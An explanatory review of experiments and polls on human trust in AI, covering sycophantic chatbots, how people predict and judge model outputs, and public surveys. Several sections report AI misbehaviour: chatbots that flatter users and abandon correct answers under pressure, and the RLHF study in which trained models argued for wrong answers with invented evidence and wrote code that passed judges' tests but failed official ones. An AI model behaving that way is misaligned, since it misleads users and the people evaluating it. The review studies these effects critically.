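A sycophantic chatbot may give worse advice than a better-designed one and still leave people better off than no advice would. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,510 people in March 2026. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill or sharing money with a stranger. After saying which way they were leaning, they either decided straight away or first talked with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and was either an ordinary version or one instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning.

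The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62 per cent of the points it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who began with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although they should have moved further apart if they had taken the chatbot's points at face value. Without a chatbot, the two sides' choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations, so the conversations closed roughly a fifth of the gap. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

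This result surprised most experts. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3 per cent had predicted that the chatbot would push choices apart. Conlon and Schwardmann note that their survey drew attention to sycophancy just before asking for the prediction, which may have made the experts more pessimistic.

The most likely explanation is that a biased adviser can still be informative. More than a third of the chatbot's points went against the user's leaning, and choices converged more in conversations where that share was larger or where the chatbot stated more facts. This fits the discounting model, in which users discount the flattery they expect and keep the useful information. The more sycophantic version raised points supporting the user's leaning 77 per cent of the time. With that version, the convergence almost disappeared, but people with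 opposite leanings ended up no further apart than those who had no chatbot.

Extra sycophancy did not make the chatbot more popular either. Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly lower on five-point scales, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Changing the underlying model had a larger effect. Participants rated GPT-5.2 more useful than GPT-4o by 0.18 points and were about 5 percentage points more likely to want it again.

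Choices that converge are not necessarily better, because most of the thirty tasks, such as deciding how generous to be, have no correct answer. The average also hides variation between tasks. Choices converged at least marginally in ten tasks and diverged in one, and the remaining nineteen gave no clear result. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are involved, as in politics or conflicts between groups.

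The unmodified chatbot in Batista and Griffiths' number game did more harm. It inflated players' confidence and suppressed discovery of the rule about as much as a version explicitly instructed to be sycophantic. This may be because players needed a counterexample, while someone deciding how much to invest can also learn from a balanced fact or an opposing argument, and Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot supplied a fair number of both.

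### Flattery that people notice

Most of these experiments change the chatbot's opinions and tone together, because instructing it to be agreeable usually affects both. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied them separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either moved towards the user's opinion or kept to a balanced view, and either complimented the user or spoke neutrally.

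Moving towards the user's opinion made the chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust when it also paid compliments, but made it seem more authentic and raised trust when it spoke neutrally. Compliments also separately raised trust by making the chatbot feel more like a social presence. Sun and Wang think that praise and agreement together lead people to suspect a motive. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) adds that the chatbot's shifts of opinion were much less noticeable without the compliments.

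A developer who responds to complaints about sycophancy by removing the compliments may leave a chatbot that still changes its opinions to suit the user. Sun and Wang's results suggest that users would then trust the chatbot more, although it would be no more honest. Their experiment covers only one topic, on which many people may not have strong views, but Cheng and colleagues found some evidence of a similar pattern. In their imagined conflicts, taking the user's side raised moral trust less when the reply had a warm, human-like style, though this result is only just statistically significant.

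*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), an earlier experiment, tested flattery that was hard to miss. One hundred people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT and half used a version built to agree with their first answer. Participants had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could choose whether to consult it on the other two. In the standard group, 47 of 50 consulted it and followed its answer every time, compared with 29 of 50 in the sycophantic group. Self-reported trust rose in the standard group and fell in the sycophantic group, by less than a point on a five-point scale.

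Half the participants never learned the correct answers, so seeing the chatbot fail cannot explain any loss of trust among them. Sixteen of them followed the sycophantic chatbot throughout. Fifteen of those sixteen said its answers were neither reliable nor accurate, and twelve blamed its habit of agreeing with them. They may have "followed" it only by keeping to their own guesses, which it repeated. The result also depends on exaggerated sycophancy, as Carro acknowledges. Many participants realised something was wrong with the chatbot, and 38 per cent said they would use language models again under other conditions, such as with the standard version.

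### The comparison group and the dose

Listing what each sycophantic chatbot competed against removes much of the apparent conflict.

| Experiment | Alternative to the sycophantic chatbot | How people judged the sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One that condemned the user's actions | More trustworthy |
| Rathje and colleagues | One that challenged the user's beliefs | Preferable and less biased |
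| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral one | More helpful and understanding |
| Sun and Wang | One that kept a balanced view | More trustworthy without compliments, less with them |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary one | Very slightly less useful |
| Carro | An ordinary one | Less trustworthy |

Sycophantic chatbots did better than critical or neutral ones, but no better than ordinary ones. Ordinary chatbots already agree with people a great deal, so comparing them with sycophantic chatbots tests a much smaller increase in sycophancy than comparing critical chatbots with sycophantic ones.

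In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no extra instructions. An "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement and kept to its position unless the user offered evidence or a good reason. The other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the objective version still ended with a correct answer 81.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 59.6 per cent for the version with no extra instructions, 44.7 per cent for the mildly sycophantic one and 8.7 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one. On questions without this pressure, all four were about equally accurate.

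Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. They gave the ordinary version an average of 4.26 out of 5 for trust and the objective version 3.73. They also rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on trust, respect or satisfaction.

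The experiments suggest that trust rises with agreement up to about the level of today's ordinary chatbots, then levels off, and can fall once the flattery becomes obvious. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have settled near the level users like best. The evidence is incomplete. Naveed and Fain had only about fifty people per version, so they could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point between the ordinary and sycophantic versions. The evidence that obvious flattery reduces trust comes mostly from Carro's experiment, which used factual questions and a much older model.

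Naveed and Fain did not vary tone and agreement separately, so it is also unclear whether people marked the objective version down for disagreeing or for how it disagreed. It was instructed to be respectful, but participants gave it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. If tone is the cause, a more tactful chatbot could be accurate and well liked, but tact would help less if people dislike the disagreement itself.

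### Topics and outcomes

The comparison group does not explain everything, because Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot neither condemned nor challenged its users, and they still preferred the sycophantic one. The topic may help explain this preference. People who describe a painful situation want to feel understood, and agreement provides that directly, but people who ask when Napoleon died want the correct date, which a chatbot that repeats their wrong guess does not give them.

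Conlon and Schwardmann found that conversations drew choices together about as much on moral tasks as on others, and about as much on subjective tasks as on objective ones. However, their moral tasks involved matters such as sharing a few dollars with a stranger, where the user has no past behaviour to defend. None of the thirty tasks resembles deciding whether to apologise to a sister. Testing the same ordinary, neutral and critical chatbots on personal conflicts, political arguments and factual questions would separate the effect of the topic from that of the comparison group.

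The experiments also measure different outcomes, so some of their findings are compatible. Cheng and colleagues asked people how right they felt and how much they trusted the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded what people chose and how useful and enjoyable they found the conversation. People could trust a chatbot too much and still make better investment decisions on average, because even slanted information can be better than none.

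Naveed and Fain found that these outcomes were only loosely connected. Their participants trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one, but changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, in 36 to 39 per cent of discussions. Their opinions moved more towards opposing the proposed policies with the objective version than with the ordinary one. Their confidence also fell more often, in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective version and 3.6 per cent with the ordinary one, although the evidence for an overall difference between the four versions is weaker for confidence. Losing confidence may be a sign of learning or just of an uncomfortable conversation, and the study does not show which. In a second study, 198 people used one of the four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the final emails were of similar quality whichever version they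 had used.

### Limits of trust ratings after a short chat

A rise in self-reported trust does not by itself show that people believe a chatbot is more accurate. To measure moral trust, Cheng and colleagues asked people whether the chatbot was truthful and had integrity, but also whether it was considerate and had goodwill. People have good reason to rate a supportive chatbot higher on the last two, even if they have no view about its accuracy. This objection applies less to the performance scale, which covered whether the chatbot was dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous, and those scores rose as well.

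Trust ratings are also a poor guide to influence. Participants whom Cheng and colleagues told that an AI system had written a reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had. But the sycophantic reply affected both groups' judgments of the conflict equally. Carro's sixteen participants went along with a chatbot that almost all of them called unreliable. A warning label might therefore lower trust ratings without protecting anyone from the advice.

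A short experiment usually ends before the advice has had any consequences. Someone who decides not to apologise because a chatbot took their side will not find out during an eight-turn conversation how the other person reacts. Trust might fall after a few such experiences, or people might blame the other person and trust the chatbot more. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment lasted three weeks, long enough for some consequences to appear, and participants did not turn against the sycophantic chatbot. But they were paid to return to it, while a dissatisfied user at home can stop. Conlon and Schwardmann reduced this problem by telling participants that their choice of chatbot might determine which one they used later, as it did for 1 per cent of them.

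The ratings also provide little evidence about whether people's trust was calibrated, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and trust on different tasks. The strongly sycophantic version abandoned correct answers under pressure in the factual test, but the people who rated it were discussing policy questions that have no agreed answer, so they had little opportunity to see the behaviour that made it untrustworthy.

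## Experiments on how well people judge and predict AI behaviour

Several research groups have asked people to predict what a model will do, or to decide whether its answer is correct, and then checked whether they were right. This comes closer to measuring calibrated trust than asking people to rate their trust in a chatbot, because a rating is hard to score as right or wrong. People did badly in most of these experiments, though they did not always overestimate the system.

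### Predicting a chatbot's choices

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, paid people to predict how a chatbot would make economic decisions. In January 2025 they recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person first made nine decisions with small sums at stake, such as how much to bet or give to a stranger. They then read the chatbot's instructions, which told it to answer for a busy user. Finally, they predicted its average choice in the same nine problems and one new one. A prediction within 10 per cent of the correct figure earned ten cents. The chatbot was GPT-4o, though the participants did not know this.

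In all nine problems, seven of which are shown here, the average prediction was much closer to participants' own average choice than to GPT-4o's.

| Decision | People's own choice | Their prediction for the chatbot | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, if the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
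| Tokens bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days that beats 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the group's average guess (0 to 100) | 51 | 49 | 24 |

He and colleagues score each average prediction from 0, if it equals people's own average choice, to 1, if it equals GPT-4o's. With P for the average prediction, X for people's average choice and Y for GPT-4o's, the score is

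r = |P − X| / (|P − X| + |P − Y|)

For the doubled gift, the prediction was 3.7 tokens from people's own choice and 31.4 from GPT-4o's, so r is about 0.1. The nine scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. The formula ignores direction, so one of them is too high. In the first bet, participants expected the chatbot to bet slightly more than they had, and their prediction scored 0.15 even though the chatbot bet far less.

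People who overestimate how similar a chatbot is to humans can either overrate or underrate it. GPT-4o gave away almost half of the user's tokens, while people typically gave about a quarter, so a user who let it decide would lose more than expected. Assuming similarity is therefore falsely reassuring, at least for users who want the chatbot to choose as they would. In the guessing game, however, the winning number was about 34, and GPT-4o's average of 24 was closer to it than the participants' 51. Participants underrated the chatbot in that game by assuming that it would play as they did. He and colleagues did not ask what participants would want an assistant to do for them, which may differ from what they do themselves.

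### Projecting one's own preferences

The participants also disagreed about what the chatbot would do, and their predictions tended to follow their own choices. Someone who gave the stranger ten tokens more than average predicted, on average, that the chatbot would give about three and a half more. Across the nine problems, the slope relating participants' predictions to their own choices ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. It should have been zero, because GPT-4o received the same instructions whoever was predicting. He et al. call this self-projection.

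The tenth problem tested whether participants were just remembering their own answers and repeating them. They predicted how much the chatbot would give out of 200 tokens, a decision they had not faced themselves. People who had been generous in the other giving problems again predicted a more generous chatbot. Their bets were much less closely related to their predictions, which suggests that they were projecting generosity in particular and not just choosing high or low numbers throughout.

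Participants who used AI tools at least two days a week did not predict more accurately than the others, and neither did paying subscribers. About one in nine participants copied text from the page, possibly to ask a chatbot for help, and their errors were about 15 per cent smaller.

In September 2025 the researchers asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead. These participants projected their own preferences about as strongly as the first group had, but their average predictions were much more accurate because the people they were predicting did resemble them. On average, they predicted that others would give away 24 tokens out of 100, and the actual average was 20. Projection is thus an ordinary habit that works fairly well for predicting people and less well for predicting GPT-4o. Participants who believe that chatbots imitate people have some reason to treat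 their own choices as evidence of what a chatbot would choose.

He and colleagues expect self-projection to persist whenever people with different preferences predict the same model. They accept that newer models may behave more as people expect, so the particular errors in the table may not last. When they compared the predictions with the choices of three other models of the time, the average prediction was usually closer to people's own choices than to the model's, but in a few cases it was closer to the model's.

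People do not always expect AI to be like them. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), 162 people rated how motivated a typical human and a language model would be to do each of 60 tasks. The two sets of ratings were not significantly correlated (−0.13), while the ratings for language models correlated moderately (0.39) with models' self-reports. Those self-reports are weak evidence about how models behave, so the second correlation does not show that people's ratings were accurate. The results do suggest that people project less onto AI when a question makes them think about how machines differ from humans. Participants in He and colleagues' study instead had to predict what a chatbot would choose for a person, which probably brought their own preferences to mind.

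### What a wrong prediction could cost

He and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to work out how projection could affect people who let an AI system decide for them. A user has to make a decision but does not know the details. Deciding without looking into them carries an expected loss of 1. Looking into them leads to the right decision but carries a loss of c. Handing the decision to the AI system causes a loss of b², because its choice is off by an amount b. A user who projects believes that the choice is off by only r × b.

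Suppose r is 0.2, the top of the range in the experiment, and the system is off by 6. The user expects to lose 1.2² = 1.44 by delegating, so never delegates and loses at most 1. If the developer improves the system so that it is off by only 4, the user expects to lose 0.8² = 0.64 by delegating. The user then delegates whenever the loss from looking into the details would be greater than 0.64, and loses 16 by doing so. The user is worse off with the better-aligned system because the improvement persuades them to delegate while the system is still too far off for delegating to be worthwhile.

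Self-projection has a similarly odd effect, in that people with very unusual preferences can do better than people with slightly unusual ones. Suppose the system serves the average person perfectly, and a user's preferences differ from the average by 1.5. This user loses 1.5² = 2.25 by delegating. If their self-projection is 0.4, they believe that the system shares 40 per cent of the difference, so they expect to lose only 0.81 and may delegate. A user who differs by 2 expects to lose 1.44 and keeps the decision.

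Nobody in the experiment delegated anything, so these consequences are still theoretical. Some people may also avoid delegating even when it would help. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes a survey of people who had scored lower than language models on the same decision tasks. They showed little interest in help from AI, even after learning how well the models had done, and did not believe it could improve their decisions. On tasks with a clear score, they seem to have underrated the models, though people can also want to make their own decisions for reasons unrelated to performance.

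### Generalising from one answer

Most people see a few of a chatbot's answers and infer how well it will answer other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this inference. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in areas such as law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

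For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. An answer about a television comedy, for example, should not change anyone's opinion of a model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones: BERT predicted an average 46 per cent chance of a revision after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. People seemed to reason as they would about a person, taking failure on an easy question as a reason to doubt the model on harder ones but success as only weak evidence of ability.

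This reasoning fails when a model's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical puzzle. It also answered an economics question correctly but got basic arithmetic wrong. In both cases, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right. In related work, Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect language models to struggle with what humans find difficult.

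A more capable model can perform worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tests the first may correctly conclude that it is good only for arithmetic. A user who tests the second may conclude that it can do all mathematics, and so also give it single-variable problems. The second model can do everything the first can, but its user gets a larger share of wrong answers.

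To test whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight of them with people's expectations, as estimated by BERT. If b is the estimated chance people give a model of answering a question correctly, a correct answer scores b and a wrong one scores α(1 − b), so a larger α penalises misplaced confidence more heavily. Setting α to 1 represents a user who relies on the model when it seems more likely than not to be right, and setting it to 99 represents one who wants to be 99 per cent sure. The researchers rescaled the totals to between 0 and 1. For the first user, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569). For the second, it had the worst (0.379), and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best (0.392).

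The reversal is small, although it has attracted attention. With α at 99, almost all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong, so the score roughly measures how much people doubted the model on those questions. On that reading, people gave GPT-4 a little over a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly on questions that it then failed, and gave Alpaca nearly the same. The gap between the best and worst of the eight models is about one percentage point, and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and a statistical estimate of people's beliefs. The evidence is stronger that people had substantial confidence in each model on questions that it got wrong.

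People might also learn with practice. Participants saw one answer from an unnamed model before making each judgment, whereas real users see many. Vafa and colleagues note that people may generalise differently from one another, and that how they generalise may change as they learn more about what language models can do.

### Judging answers under time pressure

People should be better at judging an answer they can read and check than at predicting one they haven't seen. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. In the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes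 to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Participants earned more money for correct judgments.

For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models in separate training runs. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

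Training the models increased the rate at which people approved their answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly made the answers more accurate. People also made more mistakes when judging the answers.

| | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | After | All judgments that were wrong, before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
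| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The paper's summary says that approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points, and relative to the starting rates both increases are about 60 per cent. The rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases are not due to the trained model facing harder questions. In the first reading experiment, judges made more mistakes after the model was trained than they would have made by guessing at random.

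On programming problems, judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's work than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs often passed all the judges' tests, while the original model's usually failed the first. In one case the trained model's program passed only 27 per cent of the official tests, compared with 58 per cent for the original's, yet passed every test its judge wrote. It was also harder to read, so the judge had to rely on those tests. In the reading task, the trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently and supported them with more convincing invented evidence. One judge gave an answer's statistics as a reason for agreeing with it, but the model had made them up.

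### A dispute about the training

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a re-analysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which raises serious doubts about how the reading models were trained. They had meant to build on the experiment, but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The training code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the passages averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models scored each argument without access to the story, using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself.

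If a model cannot find the right answer and its scorer cannot recognise it, training can teach the model little except how to sound right. This is an extreme case of scoring with only a partial view of outcomes, which Lang and colleagues analyse. Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model and gave both models the full story. They also switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. In the original experiment, it went from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

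They then restored the two main faults, the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model, but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains why the original model failed to improve. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline must have depended partly on the older model or its prompts. This does not quite fit Chandna and colleagues' summary, in which they attribute the misleading behaviour in their simulation entirely to the missing text.

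Wen and colleagues replied, in the version of the re-analysis posted in December 2025, that the flawed reward was part of the design. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model to represent human judges who have no time to check a long text, and that common training software also shortens texts. They still describe the effect as unintended because, they say, they did not instruct the model to deceive anyone or reward it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper does not mention these choices, and that judges in the earlier work it drew on had aids such as a tool for verifying quotations.

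Nobody designed the model to mislead people, and developers do sometimes train models on flawed rewards. But the paper presents this training as standard practice, and few developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about stories it had mostly not seen. The reading results therefore show what can happen when training goes badly wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading.

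The original results are better evidence about the judges. People did approve more of the trained model's wrong answers, even with the full passage in front of them, whatever had gone wrong in training. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how judges would have rated the repaired model. It was right much more often, but its remaining wrong answers could have been just as persuasive.

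The programming result is less affected. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that judges found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of its effect. But the experiment had only ten judges, and the rise in their error rates was only just statistically significant.

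### Checking a text against its source

Judges in the reading task could not finish a long passage in three minutes. Checking should be easier when people see a short source next to the output and have no such deadline. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* with 306 people, almost all of them native English speakers. Participants used what they believed was a translation system. It showed them an English text, a Chinese translation, and a translation of the Chinese back into English. They then rated how well the final version matched the original.

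The researchers had in fact prepared all the texts in advance. ChatGPT paraphrased each original to make it easy to read, and a researcher then made a second version by restoring content that the paraphrase had simplified or dropped. The originals were either simple stories or passages from the *Meditations* of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, in sentences averaging 72 words.

With the simple stories, people rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale and trusted the system more. With the philosophical passages, the two ratings differed by only 0.02 points, even though the easy version had lost much more of the original. Only 14 per cent of the main words that appeared in either the original or the easy version appeared in both, compared with 45 per cent for the faithful version. This measure counts a good synonym as a loss, but two automatic measures of meaning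 and translation quality also favoured the faithful version.

Mao and colleagues conclude that seeing a source does not by itself enable people to evaluate an output against it. The comparison is weaker than a fully randomised experiment because they collected ratings of the two versions in separate periods. The simple and difficult texts also differed in genre and age, and there were only two of each. A single rating of overall quality cannot show what participants valued, so they may have noticed that the easy version of Marcus Aurelius left things out and still preferred it. Their ratings were too varied to rule out a difference of up to about 0.4 points in either direction. But a user choosing a translator by these ratings would have had no reason to pick the one that kept more of the text.

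### Displaying more capabilities

Fluent output is hard to separate from the work itself, but an interface can show what a system does without changing how well it does it. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), Mao, Shi and colleagues showed 270 Reddit users in the United States a Reddit page with a built-in AI assistant. Some saw the assistant only summarise a post, while others saw it also tag the post's topics and check its facts. Half of each group also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output.

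People who saw three functions recognised that the assistant could do more, but did not reliably find it more intelligent, capable, honest or well-meaning. The explanation had no reliable effect on these opinions either. Participants who knew more about AI may have noticed the extra functions more, though the researchers describe this result as exploratory.

Participants who thought the assistant could do many things tended to find it more intelligent, and those who found it intelligent tended to trust it. But the researchers assigned the displays at random, and they found that people noticed the added functions without trusting the assistant more because of them. With only a survey, they might have concluded that adding functions builds trust. A study of this size may have missed small effects. The researchers also did not test how good the assistant's summaries and fact-checks were, so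 the experiment does not show whether participants trusted it too much.

### Which judges were misled, and what the tasks left out

The most misleading cues were ones that people normally and reasonably use to judge quality, namely a coherent argument, a program that passes a few tests and a readable text. They misled people who lacked the time or background to check further. Readers of simple stories caught the omissions with the same interface that did not visibly help readers of Marcus Aurelius. More obvious attempts to impress, such as a longer list of functions, had little effect. A warning about superficial signs would therefore miss most of the problem. Help with checking, such as marking what a translation has left out, is more promising, though Mao and colleagues did not test it.

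Projection needs a different remedy because it comes from the judge, not from anything the system displays. Regular chatbot use did not reduce it, perhaps because ordinary use rarely shows people what a chatbot would do with their money. He and colleagues gave participants no feedback between predictions, so their experiment cannot show whether people would learn from seeing the chatbot's actual choices. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, judges worked alone, without a second model to criticise the answers, and had at most ten minutes for each. Outside the experiment, a programmer can run software for weeks, and a translator's client can ask someone who speaks the language.

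In other ways, people who judge AI systems in practice have a harder job. Each task in these experiments involved one short answer, text or choice, and in most of them the researchers knew the correct result. An AI agent may work for hours, and often there is no known correct result to check its work against. The participants were members of the public, freelancers and students, and none of the experiments tested how well journalists or regulators judge a system from documents about it.

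## Surveys of public trust

In November 2025, half of American adults said they had at least some trust in the information AI provides. Four months later, another poll found that only 21 per cent thought they could trust it most or almost all of the time. Opinion probably changed little in between, since the second pollster had got much the same result in April 2025. The polls worded their questions differently, and the first figure includes people who gave a middle answer, while the second excludes people who gave a similar one.

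For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 adults how much they trusted "the information provided by AI". Five per cent answered a lot, 45 per cent some, 31 per cent not much and 19 per cent none at all. NORC counted "some" as trust, which gives a total of 50 per cent. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 adults how much of the time they could trust AI-generated information. Three per cent said almost all of the time, 18 per cent most of the time, 49 per cent only some of the time and 27 per cent hardly ever. Quinnipiac described trust as low because it grouped "only some of the time" with "hardly ever", which leaves 21 per cent in the two higher categories.

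Someone who relies on a chatbot for recipes but not for legal advice could truthfully choose the middle answer in both polls, and their trust might be well calibrated. Neither question was about a specific chatbot or task, so the answers can't be compared with an error rate.

### Chatbots, companies and AI in general

"Trust in AI" can mean trust in a chatbot's answers, trust in the companies that make chatbots, or confidence that the technology will be good for society. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 58 per cent of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all, but respondents could have had any of these meanings in mind.

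Questions about companies are more specific, but each covers a different group. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February and found that 59 per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent a year earlier. That question covers banks and employers as well as AI developers. In the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

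These opinions do not depend only on how AI systems behave. Pew's 59 per cent was the same as in 2024, but the share fell from 60 to 53 per cent among Republicans and rose from 59 to 65 per cent among Democrats. Supporters of both parties use the same chatbots, so changes in the chatbots are unlikely to explain why the parties' supporters moved in opposite directions. Many people also judge companies whose products they have never tried. According to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), about three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, to act responsibly with AI. Only 6 per cent of adults in Pew's survey used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Young adults may use it more, but most of them were probably judging Amodei by what they had heard.

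Polls about general worry over AI measure views of alignment even less directly. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but a perfectly aligned system could also do that. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from September 2026, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which is much closer to a worry about alignment. But when Quinnipiac asked people to choose that month, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm autonomously. An AI system that helps a criminal may be doing what its user intends, although its developer intended something else.

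Survey results can also depend on which answers are offered. In March, 55 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents said that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Only 39 per cent of Gallup's respondents said that AI does more harm than good, but Gallup also let them answer that it does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 per cent chose that.

A cautious answer does not always show distrust. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to imagine proof that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human. 81 per cent wanted to rely on both together, 14 per cent on a human alone and 3 per cent on the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took this as a sign of low trust. But people who believe the tool is better could still want both, because a doctor may catch some of its mistakes. The question did not say that the tool alone would be more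 accurate than the tool and a doctor together.

### Daily users who expect AI to do harm

NORC asked the same people about their use of AI, their trust in the information it provides, and the effect they expect it to have on American society over the next 20 years.

| Personal use of AI | Some or a lot of trust in its information | Expect it to make society better | Expect it to make society worse |
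|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 80% | 66% | 31% |
| Weekly | 73% | 50% | 47% |
| Occasional | 56% | 30% | 63% |
| Never | 20% | 19% | 65% |

Among daily users, 80 per cent trusted AI's information and 31 per cent expected AI to make society worse. These add up to 111 per cent, so at least 11 per cent must have given both answers. That figure is rough because the sample included only about 230 daily users. In the whole sample, where the evidence is firmer, 39 per cent of those with some or a lot of trust in AI's information expected AI to make society worse. People who gave both answers make up about a fifth of American adults.

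High use of AI and low trust in it are easy to reconcile, although Chetan Jaiswal, another computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the combination a contradiction. A person can find a chatbot useful for research, check what matters, and still expect AI to put people out of work. In Pew's survey, 49 per cent of adults used chatbots. More than half of these users said chatbots helped them to be better informed, and about one in ten said the opposite. Yet 40 per cent of all adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16 per cent expected a positive one.

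People who say they know more about AI tend to trust it more and worry about it more. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 25 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI trusted its information most or almost all of the time, compared with 12 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very concerned about AI (50 per cent against 31 per cent).

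NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other. Its figures fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if people who distrusted AI never started using it. Frequent users' greater trust is also not necessarily more accurate. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who often used AI tools were no better than others at predicting what a chatbot would choose.

### The public and the experts

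Researchers asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to assess 71 scenarios, such as AI diagnosing illness or deciding legal cases. The experts considered the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and felt more positive about them overall.

Experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did. Two people can agree on the risks and benefits of a use of AI but disagree about whether to welcome it, without either being mistaken about the technology. For example, if both score it at 6 for benefit and 4 for risk, someone who weighs the two equally gets +2, while someone who counts risk double gets −2.

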